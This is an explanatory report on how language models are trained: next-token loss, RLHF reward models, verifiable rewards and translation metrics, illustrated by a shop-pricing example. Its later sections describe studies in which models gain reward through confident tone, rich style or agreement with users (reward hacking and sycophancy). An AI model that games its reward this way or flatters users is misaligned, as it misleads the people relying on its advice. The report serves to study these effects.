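# Training signals for plausible and for correct AI outputs

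## What a training signal is, and what it can measure

A training signal is a number or label that developers use to adjust an AI model so that some of its outputs become more likely than others. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, go through several stages of training, each with its own signal. The signal may be the next word on a web page, a paid reader's choice between two replies, or the result of checking a sum. These signals measure different things, and a model can keep improving on one without improving on another.

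The rest of this report uses one example. The owner of a small shop whose sales have slipped asks an assistant whether to cut prices. The assistant recommends a 10 percent cut and gives its reasons in a few confident paragraphs. Anyone who wants to train the assistant on this exchange has to grade the reply, and the grade will depend on when they give it and what they look at.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

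Training starts with pretraining. The model receives a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The signal is the token that came next in the text, and the training procedure raises its probability. This signal favors true statements only to the extent that the text is true. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following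 a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For an assistant, the examples are requests paired with good answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but it is usually adjusted only on its predictions of the answer's tokens. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write such answers and trained on some 13,000 prompts. The signal now measures how closely the model's output resembles an answer that somebody thought good. The model learns to imitate the sample answer on pricing even if the contractor who wrote it had never run a shop.

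### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

It is much easier to tell which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of this. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that received higher rewards. RLHF gets its reward from people's preferences in three steps.

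The first step is to collect comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt. Ranking nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

The second step is to fit a reward model, a separate language model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, r. Developers adjust it until the gaps between its scores match the choices people made, on the assumption that

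probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two replies have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A reply that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95 percent chance. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula assigns to the contractor's actual choice. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding a hundred to every score would not change the fit. A high score therefore means that people would probably pick this reply over others, not that the reply is true or its advice is good. Lambert makes the same point about the underlying data, in which the chosen answer is often incorrect and sometimes every available answer is wrong.

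In the third step the assistant itself trains against the reward model. Researchers call the model in training the policy, since it amounts to a rule for choosing outputs. The policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In its basic form the quantity to maximise is the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

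where x is the prompt, y the reply, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives to that reply, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the fine-tuned model from which it started. The second term is a fine for drifting away from the starting point, and β sets its size. Without the fine, the policy tends to find replies that the reward model overrates. This step used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

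The number that trains the assistant reflects what the shop owner wants only indirectly. She asked the question, a contractor guessed what a person like her would want, and the reward model predicted the contractor's choice. Both steps introduce error. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When they trained reward models on some contractors' choices and tested them on others', the predictions were right 69.6 percent of the time. They also acknowledge that what a user intended may differ from what a contractor took the prompt to mean.

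RLHF worked very well as measured by human preference. Contractors preferred the replies of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Many developers have since replaced some or all of the human readers with an AI judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output.

### Verifiable rewards

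For some tasks, a program can check the model's output and compute the reward, which is then called a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on such rewards. This method keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The program extracts the final answer from the reply, compares it with 77, and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the model's function on inputs whose correct outputs are known.

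Training then repeats a cycle of sampling several answers to each question and shifting the policy towards the correct ones. If the model solves a problem every time or never, all its answers earn the same reward and there is nothing to shift towards, so many teams keep only the problems that their starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. When the model answers a maths problem sixteen times, every answer can be marked. But if it gives the shop owner sixteen replies about her prices, she can act on only one, and nobody finds out how the other fifteen would have fared.

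An automatic check also tests only what its author included. Lambert's sample coding task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the tests check only n = 0, 1 and 10. The sample solution passes all three and earns the full reward. But it calls itself twice at almost every step, so an ordinary computer would need more than a million years to compute the hundredth Fibonacci number with it.

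Developers now combine these signals. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that mixes verifiable rewards with scores from AI judges, over roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Lambert writes that some 2026 recipes go further, training several specialist models, sometimes ten or more, and then distilling them into one. A question about shop prices would presumably fall under general chat, where no program can check the answer and a judge has to grade it as written.

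### What can be known about the reply, and when

The table sets out what someone could learn about the reply on prices, with rough times for one imaginary shop.

| Question | When the answer arrives | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply grammatical? | At once | Plausibility |
| Does it persuade an expert who reads it? | Minutes | Plausibility |
| Do its factual claims hold? | An hour | Correctness |
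| Did the shop do better? | Six months | Outcome |
| Was the advice the reason? | Perhaps never | Outcome, with a comparison |

The last row differs from the others both in its date and in what can be measured. After six months, the accounts show whether profits rose, but not what profits would have been if the owner had left her prices alone. Waiting longer won't add that information.

### Three meanings of "correct"

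People call a reply correct when its claims are true, when its advice serves the person who follows it, or when its idea works once someone tries it. These standards hardly differ in arithmetic, but a reply used in a shop can meet one and fail another.

Suppose the owner sells 1,000 items a month at $20 each, and each item costs her $14. She earns $6,000 a month before rent and wages. The assistant writes that lower prices usually bring more sales, that a nearby competitor has cut its prices, and that at $18 she would still make money on every item. All of this is true. She cuts her price to $18, and sales rise to 1,200. But her margin has dropped from $6 to $4, so she now earns $4,800. She needed 1,500 sales to keep earning $6,000, which the assistant didn't mention.

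The advice was bad even though every sentence in it was true and the price cut did bring more sales, as predicted. A neighbour with the same sales and prices, but whose goods cost $5 an item, would have gained from the same cut. If customers had responded the same way, the neighbour's monthly profit would have risen from $15,000 to $15,600. Whether the advice helps someone depends on facts about that person that are not in the reply.

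A false reply could also have left her better off. Suppose the assistant had told her to hold her prices because the competitor was about to close, when it was not. If she had followed that advice and sales had held up, she would have kept her $6,000. A fact-checker would still fail this reply, while passing the one that cost her money.

### Plausibility, correctness and outcome signals compared

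A plausibility signal is feedback on how an output seems to a judge who has not checked it against the world. A correctness signal comes from comparing a claim with a known answer or existing evidence. An outcome signal comes from seeing later how a predicted event turned out, or what happened after somebody acted on advice or an idea.

Whether a signal measures plausibility or correctness depends on what the judge did, not on who the judge was. A contractor who reads the reply on prices and likes it gives a plausibility signal, but if he looks up what the competitor charges, he gives a correctness signal. Some of what RLHF collects is therefore about correctness. Ouyang and colleagues found that their models made up information 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3, on tasks such as summarising, where the contractor has the source text and can catch an invention. The shop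 owner's own thumbs-up, given as she finishes reading, is still a plausibility signal, even though her profits are at stake. Her verdict six months later can reflect the consequences. The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton distinguish human prejudgement from consequences in this way, and The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* gives their example of a cake judged by its taste.

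The three signals differ widely in delay and cost. Lambert's figures for 2026 put one human comparison at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and one from an AI model at less than a cent. A person can make a judgment in minutes, but a typical contract for bulk judgments delivers them in batches over six weeks. Automatic checks cost next to nothing to run once somebody has written the answers or the tests. An outcome signal costs whatever the advice costs the person who took it. In the example above, a single label costs $7,200, which is $1,200 a month for six months.

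Noise, the random error in a signal, follows a less regular pattern. Checking a sum produces almost none. Lambert offers a rule of thumb for preferences: human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased, meaning their errors lean the same way. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias. The rule seems to understate human bias, since Lambert's book also lists several biases of human raters, including a preference for long answers and for agreement with their own views. A shop's profits also depend on the weather, the season and the competitor's plans, so one shop's profits over half a year may be a very poor measure of the advice.

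Training signals also differ in how easily the model can influence its own grade. A plausibility signal is the easiest to influence, because the judge sees only text that the model wrote. Length, confidence and tone can all raise the score without improving the advice, which is one form of reward hacking. A model graded on correctness cannot change the facts, but it can pick safer claims, and a reply made up of truisms would pass any fact-check. If the signal is the shop's results, the wording can't win over customers directly, because they never read the reply. But a persuasive reply may still affect how thoroughly the owner carries out the plan and how favorably she reports the result.

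This makes outcomes attractive and also explains why developers mostly do without them. Ouyang and colleagues ran into the difficulty early, when they asked contractors to mark replies as "potentially harmful". They stopped because it required too much guessing about how people would use the replies. They asked instead about things a reader can see in the text, such as violent content or contempt for a protected group.

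The difficulty remains for systems that act for themselves, by editing files or sending messages. *Echo* (2026), a paper on learning from the use of deployed agents, notes that such a system gathers a lot of experience, but nothing in its surroundings automatically indicates whether an action met the user's real aim. Similarly, the shop's till will record every sale for six months, but somebody still has to work out how those sales relate to the advice.

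## Signals for grammar and fluency

Language models wrote good English several years before their factual claims became dependable, and developers did not have to reward them for grammar. This is mostly because almost every token in pretraining tests the model's command of the language.

### What the next-token loss rewards

For a text of T tokens, pretraining minimises

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T),

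where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing, one at 0.37 adds 1 nat, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6 nats.

Suppose the training text includes a 200-token answer to a question like the shop owner's, and the model's loss on it averages 1 nat per token, or 200 nats in total. One token gives the key fact, the number of sales she needs at the lower price. The model assigns the right number a probability of 0.6, so this token adds −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats, about 0.26 percent of the total. Becoming certain of the number would reduce the total loss by only that amount. The model could get the same reduction by lowering its loss on each of the other 199 tokens by 0.0026 nats, for example by predicting commas and prepositions slightly better.

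Training gives a model a stronger signal for grammar than for specific facts, partly because grammatical rules recur more often. Millions of documents follow the rule that "she" goes with "needs" and not "need", while the break-even figure for one shop may appear only once.

The model still learns facts that recur often, such as Einstein's birthday, despite the 0.26 percent share. Once it predicts the grammar well, most of the remaining loss comes from content. But the loss doesn't weight facts more heavily than other text. Giving the actual next token a probability of 0.6 adds 0.51 nats to the loss, whether the alternatives are wrong numbers or harmless synonyms.

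Language models once struggled with grammar too. Trigram models, which dominated in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same opening with "He". A trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it gives "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities after both openings. If the two openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. Later models could use the whole sentence, and the next-token signal was then enough to teach them the right pronoun.

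### Perplexity, acceptability and word overlap

Perplexity is e raised to the average next-token loss. For the 200-token answer it is e¹, or about 2.7, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A developer can grade a reply by computing its perplexity under a second model. A low value shows that the text is predictable. Good prose is often predictable, but so are clichés, repeated sentences and popular misconceptions. An accurate reply full of unfamiliar figures may well have a higher perplexity than a false one made of familiar statements.

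Acceptability judgments record whether a sentence sounds right to someone who knows the language. The best-known collection, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), contains roughly 10,000 sentences from linguistics publications, each labeled as acceptable or unacceptable. A model trained on them can grade new sentences. Such a model should accept "You will earn more at $18 than at $20" whether or not the shop would actually earn more at the lower price. Because it grades sentences one at a time, it would also accept two well-formed sentences that contradict each other.

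Word-overlap scores compare an output with a reference text that a person wrote. The most widely used is BLEU, which researchers at IBM devised in 2001 for machine translation. For each length from one to four words, BLEU finds the share of word sequences in the machine translation that also occur in the human one, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It lowers the score if the machine translation is too short.

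If the human translation is "the shop should not cut its prices this year" and the machine leaves out "not", the shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that match the reference are 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 2/5. With a length penalty of 0.88, its BLEU score is 0.61 out of 1. Another version, "this year the store ought to keep prices where they are", has the right meaning but scores 0 because it shares no three-word run with the reference. Developers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, which makes such extremes less common, but a missing "not" still lowers the score very little. BLEU is a crude correctness signal, while perplexity and acceptability are plausibility signals.

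### Fluency and accuracy in machine translation

Translation researchers had to separate good prose from accurate content in the 1960s, when the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reviewed machine translation for the US government. ALPAC paid the psychologist John B. Carroll to work out how to grade translations. In ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966), thirty-six raters, half of whom knew Russian, graded sentences from six English translations of a Russian book, three by people and three by machines.

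Each sentence received two ratings on nine-point scales. For intelligibility, raters read the translation without the original. For fidelity, they then read the original, or a careful English version of it, and rated how much it added to or corrected what they had understood. The more they learned from the original, the less faithful the translation was. Carroll (1966), in his journal article of the same title, explains that he wanted both scales because a translation could be perfectly clear and still completely contradict the original.

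In practice this rarely happened. Raters who knew no Russian gave the human translations average intelligibility scores between 7.36 and 8.30, and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. The six translations ranked in the same order for fidelity, and the two scales gave different information for only a few sentences. A reader could therefore have judged these translations quite well by their English alone, because the machine systems of 1966 garbled grammar and meaning together. But if every translation reads well, fluency no longer varies enough to predict accuracy.

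Later evaluations kept the distinction under new names. *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) describes a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that rated machine translations for adequacy and fluency in its 1993 round. Adequacy is how much of the information in a professional translation also appears in the machine translation. Fluency is whether the machine translation reads like good English, regardless of its accuracy.

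As Martindale and Carpuat (2018) recount in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, the annual Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) asked judges to rate both fluency and adequacy in 2006 and 2007. The judges agreed with one another too little, so the organisers switched to ranking whole translations against each other. In 2017 they made direct ratings official again, on a 100-point scale adjusted for each judge's scoring habits, but they collected only adequacy ratings because fluency and adequacy ratings had correlated so highly. Martindale and Carpuat suspect that fluency was influencing the adequacy ratings, in which case the single rating measured overall quality.

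*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) argues that accuracy and naturalness trade off against each other under every accuracy metric, and recommends a return to rating them separately. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that most popular automatic metrics lean towards adequacy. The WMT procedures for testing those metrics lean the same way, because of the mix of translations in the test data. A developer who trains on one combined score therefore adopts someone else's weighting of the two qualities, often without knowing what it is.

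### Readers who trusted fluent mistranslations

By 2018, neural translation systems produced much more fluent text than older systems, but their fluent sentences sometimes had little to do with the source. Martindale and Carpuat call a translation misleading when it is fluent but inaccurate. They found 434 misleading translations among 43,911 system outputs from the 2016 WMT competition, about 1 percent. They wanted to know how readers would react to such a translation.

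Eighty-nine adults in the United States read five machine translations of news passages. After each, they rated their trust in the system, then saw a human translation and rated their trust again. The groups differed only in the fourth translation, which was good for 29 people, clumsy for 32 and misleading for 28. The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading one lowered it by 0.21, which did not differ significantly from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Trust in the misleading translation itself rose slightly after readers saw the human version, from 3.00 to 3.11, though this could easily be chance.

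The study was a pilot with one example of each kind of error, and the readers had nothing at stake. Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether people had understood the human translation, so some may not have noticed the contradiction. Distrusting the clumsy text was also reasonable, since half of the otherwise careful readers got its meaning wrong.

In a larger follow-up, *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, translation errors could lead participants to the wrong answer. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 visitors to a museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost there. Visitors read her messages with an English translation, chose which of two pictures matched, and immediately learned whether they were right. In one message, she wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The translation began "Write letters and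 signs", which suggested a wall of sticky notes instead of the correct picture, a decorated floor.

Visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not inaccuracies, and those with no Spanish noticed neither. People without good Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when the translation pointed to it, and the type of error made no significant difference to their confidence.

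Xiao and colleagues also asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, how willing they were to use the translator again. The average was 3.00 after inaccuracies that did not affect the choice of picture, 2.90 after inaccuracies that did, and 2.81 after clumsy English. The gaps are small, but both lower averages differ significantly from the first. Inaccuracy reduced people's willingness only when they had acted on it and learned they were wrong, which is a small-scale outcome signal.

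### False statements from error-free text

The arithmetic of the loss explains why a model learns facts slowly, but not why a model that lacks a fact makes one up. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to invented facts even if every sentence in the training text is true.

They compare generating statements with judging them. Take all plausible statements and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. In a test called Is-It-Valid, half the statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The bound is then

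err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_IIV is the share of the test it gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often statements from the training source fall there.

A model can fail the test by accepting errors or by rejecting valid statements. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model also generates that error at least that often. Each valid statement it rejects has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. A calibrated model still assigns the right total probability to statements below the threshold, so any of that probability not assigned to valid statements must go to errors. The factor of 2 corrects for the test's equal mix of valid statements and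 errors.

Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the training text and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. With one valid answer and δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, which is also how often a random date is wrong. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, whereas a model can learn the patterns that separate correct spellings from incorrect ones.

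How many such facts will a model lack? Kalai and colleagues use an estimator due to Alan Turing: the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear once, then about 20 percent of birthday questions from the same source should concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. In the formal version, which holds with at least 99 percent probability,

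err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share that occurs once, |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The third term matters more than it may seem to. With δ = 0 and s at 20 percent, the guaranteed error rate for birthdays is about 18 percent with 100 million examples and under 8 percent with one million. With ten thousand examples the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

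The result assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that users' questions resemble those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. They also assume that each answer is random and independent of the others, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for facts that a model could infer from something else it knows. The result also assumes that δ is small. Training should ensure this, because if δ were not zero, rescaling all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor would lower the loss.

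Several researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable, but Kalai and colleagues reject this for anything beyond a base model. Their counterexample is a program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but it predicts ordinary text very badly, so its δ is large. Later training can likewise move a model away from calibration and towards admitting ignorance, although most tests give no credit for admitting it.

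The bound also leaves out errors that nobody could identify from the prompt and reply alone, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. One example is the advice to cut prices, which cost the shop owner money but would have paid off for her neighbour.

### Keeping fluency without rewarding it

If fluency comes from pretraining, the later stages only need to preserve it. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Norwegian Bokmål, which has about five million speakers but no collection of sample answers by native writers. Developers working in such languages usually machine-translate English answers and fine-tune on them. The translations carry traces of English phrasing, known as translationese, which the model learns.

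Samuel and colleagues started with a model pretrained extensively on Norwegian. They fine-tuned it briefly on 1,000 English conversations to teach it to answer requests, then trained it with reinforcement learning in Norwegian. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt, and an AI judge scored them on criteria such as correctness, safety and conciseness, but not fluency. The judge wrote poor Norwegian. For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same Norwegian model on machine-translated answers to the same prompts.

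Five native speakers then compared replies for fluency alone, over 300 pairs. With ties counted as half a win, the model trained with reinforcement learning won 67.5 percent of its comparisons with the model trained on translations and 91.8 percent with its own judge. The first gap is modest, and the speakers found about a third of those pairs equally fluent.

The choice of judge made almost no difference to the trained model's fluency. Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight judges, whose own Norwegian scored between 39 and 84 percent on an automatic measure of fluency. The trained models all scored between 92 and 94 percent, and the correlation between a judge's fluency and that of the model it trained was 0.07.

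The team attributes this to the model training only on its own replies, which were already in fluent Norwegian. Fine-tuning on translations instead pushed the model towards sentences it would not have written. Even a small amount of translated text did harm. When the team translated the 1,000 English conversations into Norwegian before the first stage, the final score fell from 94.2 to 91.0. Four passes over the English originals reduced it only to 92.8.

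Samuel and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and the training also penalized drifting from the starting model, which may have helped preserve its fluency. They built their automatic measure from the same Norwegian model they were training, so it might favor that model's style, though it ranked the three main models in the same order as the native speakers did. The approach also needs a fluent model to start with, which may not be possible for a language with too little text for pretraining.

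## What human raters and automated judges reward

Suppose the shop owner asks how many items she must sell at $18 to earn as much as she did at $20, and a contractor compares two replies. Reply A states firmly that she needs to sell about 1,110. That would match her old revenue of $20,000, but it ignores what the goods cost her. Reply B says, with several hedges, that she probably needs to sell about 1,500, which is correct. The contractor finds A more helpful and selects it. The reward model will learn from that choice, but the choice doesn't record why the contractor preferred A.

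### From a choice to a score

The formula given earlier for fitting a reward model to such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. In compact form,

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Suppose that for typical contractors, truth adds 0.5 to a reply's score r and a confident tone adds 0.8. Reply A, which is confident but wrong, then scores 0.8, and reply B, which is correct but hesitant, scores 0.5. Since sigmoid(0.3) is about 0.57, contractors would prefer reply A about 57 percent of the time.

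Hiring more contractors of the same kind would not help. Each choice widens or narrows the gap between the two scores in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. If 57 contractors in 100 pick A, the two sides balance when A's score is about 0.3 higher, because the model then gives A a probability of 0.57, and 57 × 0.43 = 43 × 0.57. The reward model settles at that gap, with the wrong number scored higher, and more votes would only make the estimate of the gap more precise.

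Which replies the contractors compare also matters. If every pair contained a true, confident reply and a false, hesitant one, the gap would be 1.3 and the better reply would win 79 percent of the time. A reward model could fit those votes perfectly by assigning 1.3 to truth and 0 to confidence, or the reverse. Only pairs in which truth and confidence conflict can separate their effects, and a dataset may contain few such pairs.

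### Confident wording and unnoticed errors

The 0.5 and 0.8 are invented, but an early experiment measured something close to them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowd workers marked each text for ten kinds of error. A separate group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it by much less.

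Hosking and colleagues then gave the models hidden instructions to answer assertively, cautiously, in simple words, or in technical language. Crowd workers again marked the errors, and the team carefully checked 300 of the replies itself to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of replies with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone requested | Crowd workers | Researchers |
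|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers reported a little over half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious replies, and less than a quarter as many in every other tone. They also ranked the tones backwards, reporting the most errors in the cautious replies, which had the fewest, and the fewest in the assertive ones. The cautious replies may have been more accurate simply because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

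The instructions asked crowd workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But the job paid 60p per pair of replies, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took under three minutes. In that time, a worker had to read both replies and check each for seven kinds of error.

The researchers' own figures are rough because they knew what they were looking for and their 300 replies, divided among five tones, left only about 60 for each. The difference between 20.3 and 24.6 percent is therefore two or three replies, but the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 percent is much too large to explain that way. A later paper, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), points in the same direction, reporting this overreliance in several languages.

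Psychologists' partial explanation is that people tend to judge a statement true when it is easy to take in, a quality called processing fluency. The best-replicated example is the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Students came to rate the statements repeated in every session as more credible, whether or not they were true, and many experiments since have found the same. Repetition makes a sentence easier to process, and leaving out hedges may too. But ease can't be the whole explanation, because the crowd workers reported about as many errors in simple replies as in technical ones.

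Reasons also affect what people find believable. An assistant rarely gives an answer without arguing for it, so a rater usually reads both. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such arguments in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They took 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, half from a set on social situations and half from one on general common sense, and kept the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a short argument for each answer and another against it. People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

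Arguments in favor raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points in the social set and 0.45 in the general set, but lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it look less certain. The lead of right answers over wrong ones shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03 in the social set and from 1.94 to 1.05 in the general set. When raters saw arguments on both sides, the lead was 0.97 and 1.46, still below the original values.

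The ratings without arguments came from an earlier round of data collection, and in the social set the overall change from favorable arguments fell just short of statistical significance. The "right" answer to such a question is the one most people find most plausible. The experiment therefore shows that a few sentences of argument can change a rating even on subjects everyone knows well, whereas most raters would know less about shop pricing.

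### Agreement and correction

A model can appeal to a particular user by agreeing with them, whereas a confident tone can appeal to anyone. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In another early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked whether human choices reward sycophancy.

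"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user. A regression on those features correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a reply's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, but truthfulness also raised a reply's chances.

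For each of 266 common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues' second test compared a correction with a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45 percent of the time.

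The 95 percent figure overstates the preference for agreement. The bare corrections gave no details, while the agreeing replies were the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by another reward model, so they were also more polished. The 45 percent figure comes from a fairer comparison and is low enough to show that explaining a correction helps a great deal. Five crowd workers without internet access judged each pair of replies. They also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were judging replies to someone else's stated belief, and the shop owner might find it harder to reward a reply that contradicts her own.

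Agreeing with users isn't always a fault, since they are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement and to place each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to open endorsement. The grader matched the majority label of human experts on 92 percent of test items. In HH-RLHF, the winning reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected choices in five countries. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three datasets.

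The gap also varied with the user's claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, raters favored agreement much more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback does not broadly train models to flatter users. Their Chatbot Arena figures fit that conclusion less well, because the preference for agreement there was strongest for invalid moral claims. This may be because Chatbot Arena voters were judging responses to their own claims, while the crowd workers behind HH-RLHF were only playing the part of the user. *A Rational Analysis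 of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people trusted agreeable models more and rated them as less biased, which would make flattery hard for users to notice.

A reward model could learn to reward agreement rather than accuracy even from a dataset that mostly rewards agreement with valid claims. If most users in the data are right, responses that agree with them are usually also accurate, so the votes don't show which quality raters preferred.

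### Reward models and AI judges

With automated judges, researchers can vary style and content separately and repeat the comparison thousands of times. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write both the right and the wrong reply to each prompt, so that neither came from a better writer. They made three versions of each reply: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings, bold type and lists. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine combinations, and in three of them the wrong reply has the richer style.

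Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward, one of the best, was right about 70 percent of the time overall but only 46.6 percent of the time, worse than chance, when the wrong reply had the richer style. Another reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it false, scored 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the false version's score to 4.66.

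AI judges showed a similar weakness. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) took one model's replies to a standard set of questions, changed one thing about them at a time, and had GPT-4o-mini compare them with a fixed set of rival replies. Changing one important fact in every reply lowered the model's score by 13 percent. Having the replies shortened, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63 percent, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96 percent.

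The judge in that experiment was a small model. A reader might fairly object to sarcasm, but the penalty for brevity is harder to defend. Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate style, correctness and three other qualities, and to give an overall verdict. Across the models they compared, the correlation with overall scores was 0.999 for style and 0.88 for correctness. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with altered replies, because the same judge gave all the ratings and a good impression on one quality may have raised the others.

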